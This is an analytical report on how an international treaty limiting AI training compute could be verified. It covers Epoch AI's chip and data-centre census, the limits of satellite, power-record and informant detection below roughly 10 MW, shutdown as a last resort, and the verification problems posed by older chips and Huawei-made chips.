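Inspections and signed replies cover only the chips that a verifier already knows about. To enforce a limit on training, the verifier would also have to look for undeclared data centres. A census of AI chips and data centres by the research group Epoch AI is the best public evidence of how much an outsider can find. Its researchers rely mostly on public sources and have no right to enter the buildings.

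### Epoch AI's census

Epoch AI counts chip owners and data centres separately. Its *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chip companies' earnings, analysts' figures and press reports, then divides the chips among buyers using similar sources. This method doesn't track individual chips, so it might show roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but not where they are or who is using them.

To count data centres, researchers start with company announcements, news reports and earlier databases. They find each site on satellite images, look for permits and company documents, and estimate how many chips it could run.

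In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory report that Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

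The 15% figure is older than their paper and measures computing power, not the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide. Coverage has since about tripled, reaching 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46% for 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

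The remaining 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States. The rapid rise in coverage suggests that researchers could find many more large sites if they kept looking. The rise is much weaker evidence about small sites, because the 99 sites Epoch AI lists have an average capacity of about 206 megawatts (MW).

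### What each method can detect

Satellites can detect the equipment that a large data centre needs outside its walls. Epoch's researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Mistakes can be large, however. When the researchers misidentified the cooling system at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model produced an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

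The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where researchers judged that buildings were in use, based partly on coloured streaks that moving fans left in satellite images. They estimate the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger site in the same region, with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Satellite images can show where a building is and that it is in use, but not what its chips are computing.

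Electricity records could expose a data centre that looks ordinary from above, because it uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating state could block.

Purchase and customs records can show that chips exist before investigators know where they are. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap gives investigators a reason to look for a building housing such chips, although it does not identify one.

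Informants can explain what a site is for, which the other methods rarely reveal. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim. The value of these methods depends on how many people know the secret. If each employee had an independent 1% chance of reporting a hidden site in a given year, a site with 200 employees would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. Fear of punishment could make both figures much lower.

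Weak methods can be useful together if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a site, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

### Below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for facilities above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. A facility drawing that much power could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

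A data centre with 1,000 H100 equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, as do many other businesses.

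The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find sites below 10 MW. But the threshold is for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

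The number of H100 equivalents that 10 MW can support also depends on how efficient the chips are. At Horinger's estimated efficiency, 10 MW would support about 4,800. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has 1.112 million H100 equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, which implies about 11,800 per 10 MW. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit below the satellite threshold.

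Whether small sites matter depends on the treaty's limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training operations, two at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to reach different limits in 289 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Limit on operations | H100s needed | Approximate power | Can satellites find an unconcealed site? |
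|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Unreliably |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | No |

The proposal with the lowest limit also calls for monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites would be almost useless for finding undeclared clusters that small.

### Why hidden capacity might defeat a treaty first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three sub-problems:

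- **Escape from control:** Chips in monitored facilities must not be able to break the agreement undetected.
- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** New chips must go into monitored facilities.
- **Hidden capacity:** The verifier must find existing chips outside those facilities.

They argue that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can monitor a known chip in the same way whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or 100, although they will have more sites to cover. They can track new chips from the factory, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. A secret chip factory would also be larger and easier to find than a small data centre. But smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, so inspectors have more buildings to check.

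Tracking new chips would still make the search easier. If none could reach hidden sites, the verifier would mainly need to find chips that existed when the treaty began.

The argument covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It assesses technical feasibility but not legal or commercial obstacles, and it does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Control over new chips could fail at any threshold if one government kept inspectors out of its factories. Hidden capacity may be the hardest technical problem, but political resistance could mean that uncontrolled acquisition defeats a treaty first.

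### Shutdown as a last resort

Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort if inspectors cannot establish what a monitored facility is doing, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. They are right physically, since a chip without power cannot compute. Outsiders could get some evidence of compliance from satellite images showing whether the cooling fans had stopped.

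Inspectors could demand a shutdown, but the operator and its government control the power. A state willing to expel inspectors, as North Korea did, could also restart the chips. Even an otherwise compliant government might resist because of the cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, shutting down the 824 MW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would idle about $31 billion of investment.

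Shutdown also does not affect chips that inspectors have not found or models that someone has already copied elsewhere. It is therefore guaranteed to be available only if the host state keeps cooperating and the verifier knows where all the chips are. The host state may stop cooperating during the same dispute that makes a last resort necessary.

### Chips sold before the scheme

If a scheme started in 2027, more than 20 million AI chips would already have been sold. Some, such as the H100, have a device key and might be able to join through a firmware update, but their owners would have to install it. Others lack security features that a verifier could trust. External power and network sensors might cover these chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is unclear whether they would work in every case.

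Scher and Thiergart also mention adding a second processor beside an existing chip to report its location. Like inspectors' counts and cameras, this works only if the owner reveals the chip.

Older chips' share of global computing power is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI put the total at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents when it launched its data-centre database in November 2025, and it expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. By the end of that year, the older chips would provide less than 40% of the combined total, though they would be just as useful for a hidden run.

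### Chips made in China

American export law cannot require Huawei to put a US-approved verification mechanism in chips it makes and sells in China. This matters little for enforcing controls on Nvidia's exports, but a treaty would have to cover both countries' chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. About a third of the 2026 chips would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

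Huawei is one of several Chinese suppliers. The market-research firm IDC found that Huawei had 28% of China's data-centre AI chip market in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). A Chinese-language report on the same data, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000 chips and gives four other Chinese companies a combined 19% of the market. Huawei and those four would together have shipped about 940,000 chips in six months.

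Some of these chips will go to sites large enough for satellites to find. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, initially to run models rather than train them. Nominally, they would provide about 80,000 H100 equivalents. But public knowledge of China's data centres is incomplete, and US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's figures for China as lower bounds.

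Huawei's small share compared with Nvidia's could falsely reassure a treaty partner. Just 1% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output would provide 8,800 H100 equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months if the chips were as efficient in practice as H100s. Huawei's less mature software would probably lengthen the run.

### Why a state might hide chips

A state that tampers with declared chips has to defeat their security and then hope that inspectors do not notice. Using undeclared chips avoids both problems, and a manufacturer's security update would not end the violation. But if inspectors found an undeclared data centre, the state would find it much harder to explain as a technical fault than a missing signature or a damaged seal.

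Inspectors could look for missing chips by drawing up a balance for a whole country, as nuclear inspectors do for a plant. The result would be only as accurate as the production figures. If outsiders underestimated Huawei's 2026 output by 10%, they would miss 150,000 chips, or about 88,000 H100 equivalents. At H100 efficiency, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

A search for a single large site might also miss a run spread over smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together, which is one reason they prefer to track chips through the supply chain. Inspectors at chip factories could count the chips instead of relying on outside estimates. For China, inspectors would need access to the factories that make Huawei's processors and memory, and to the data centres that use them.
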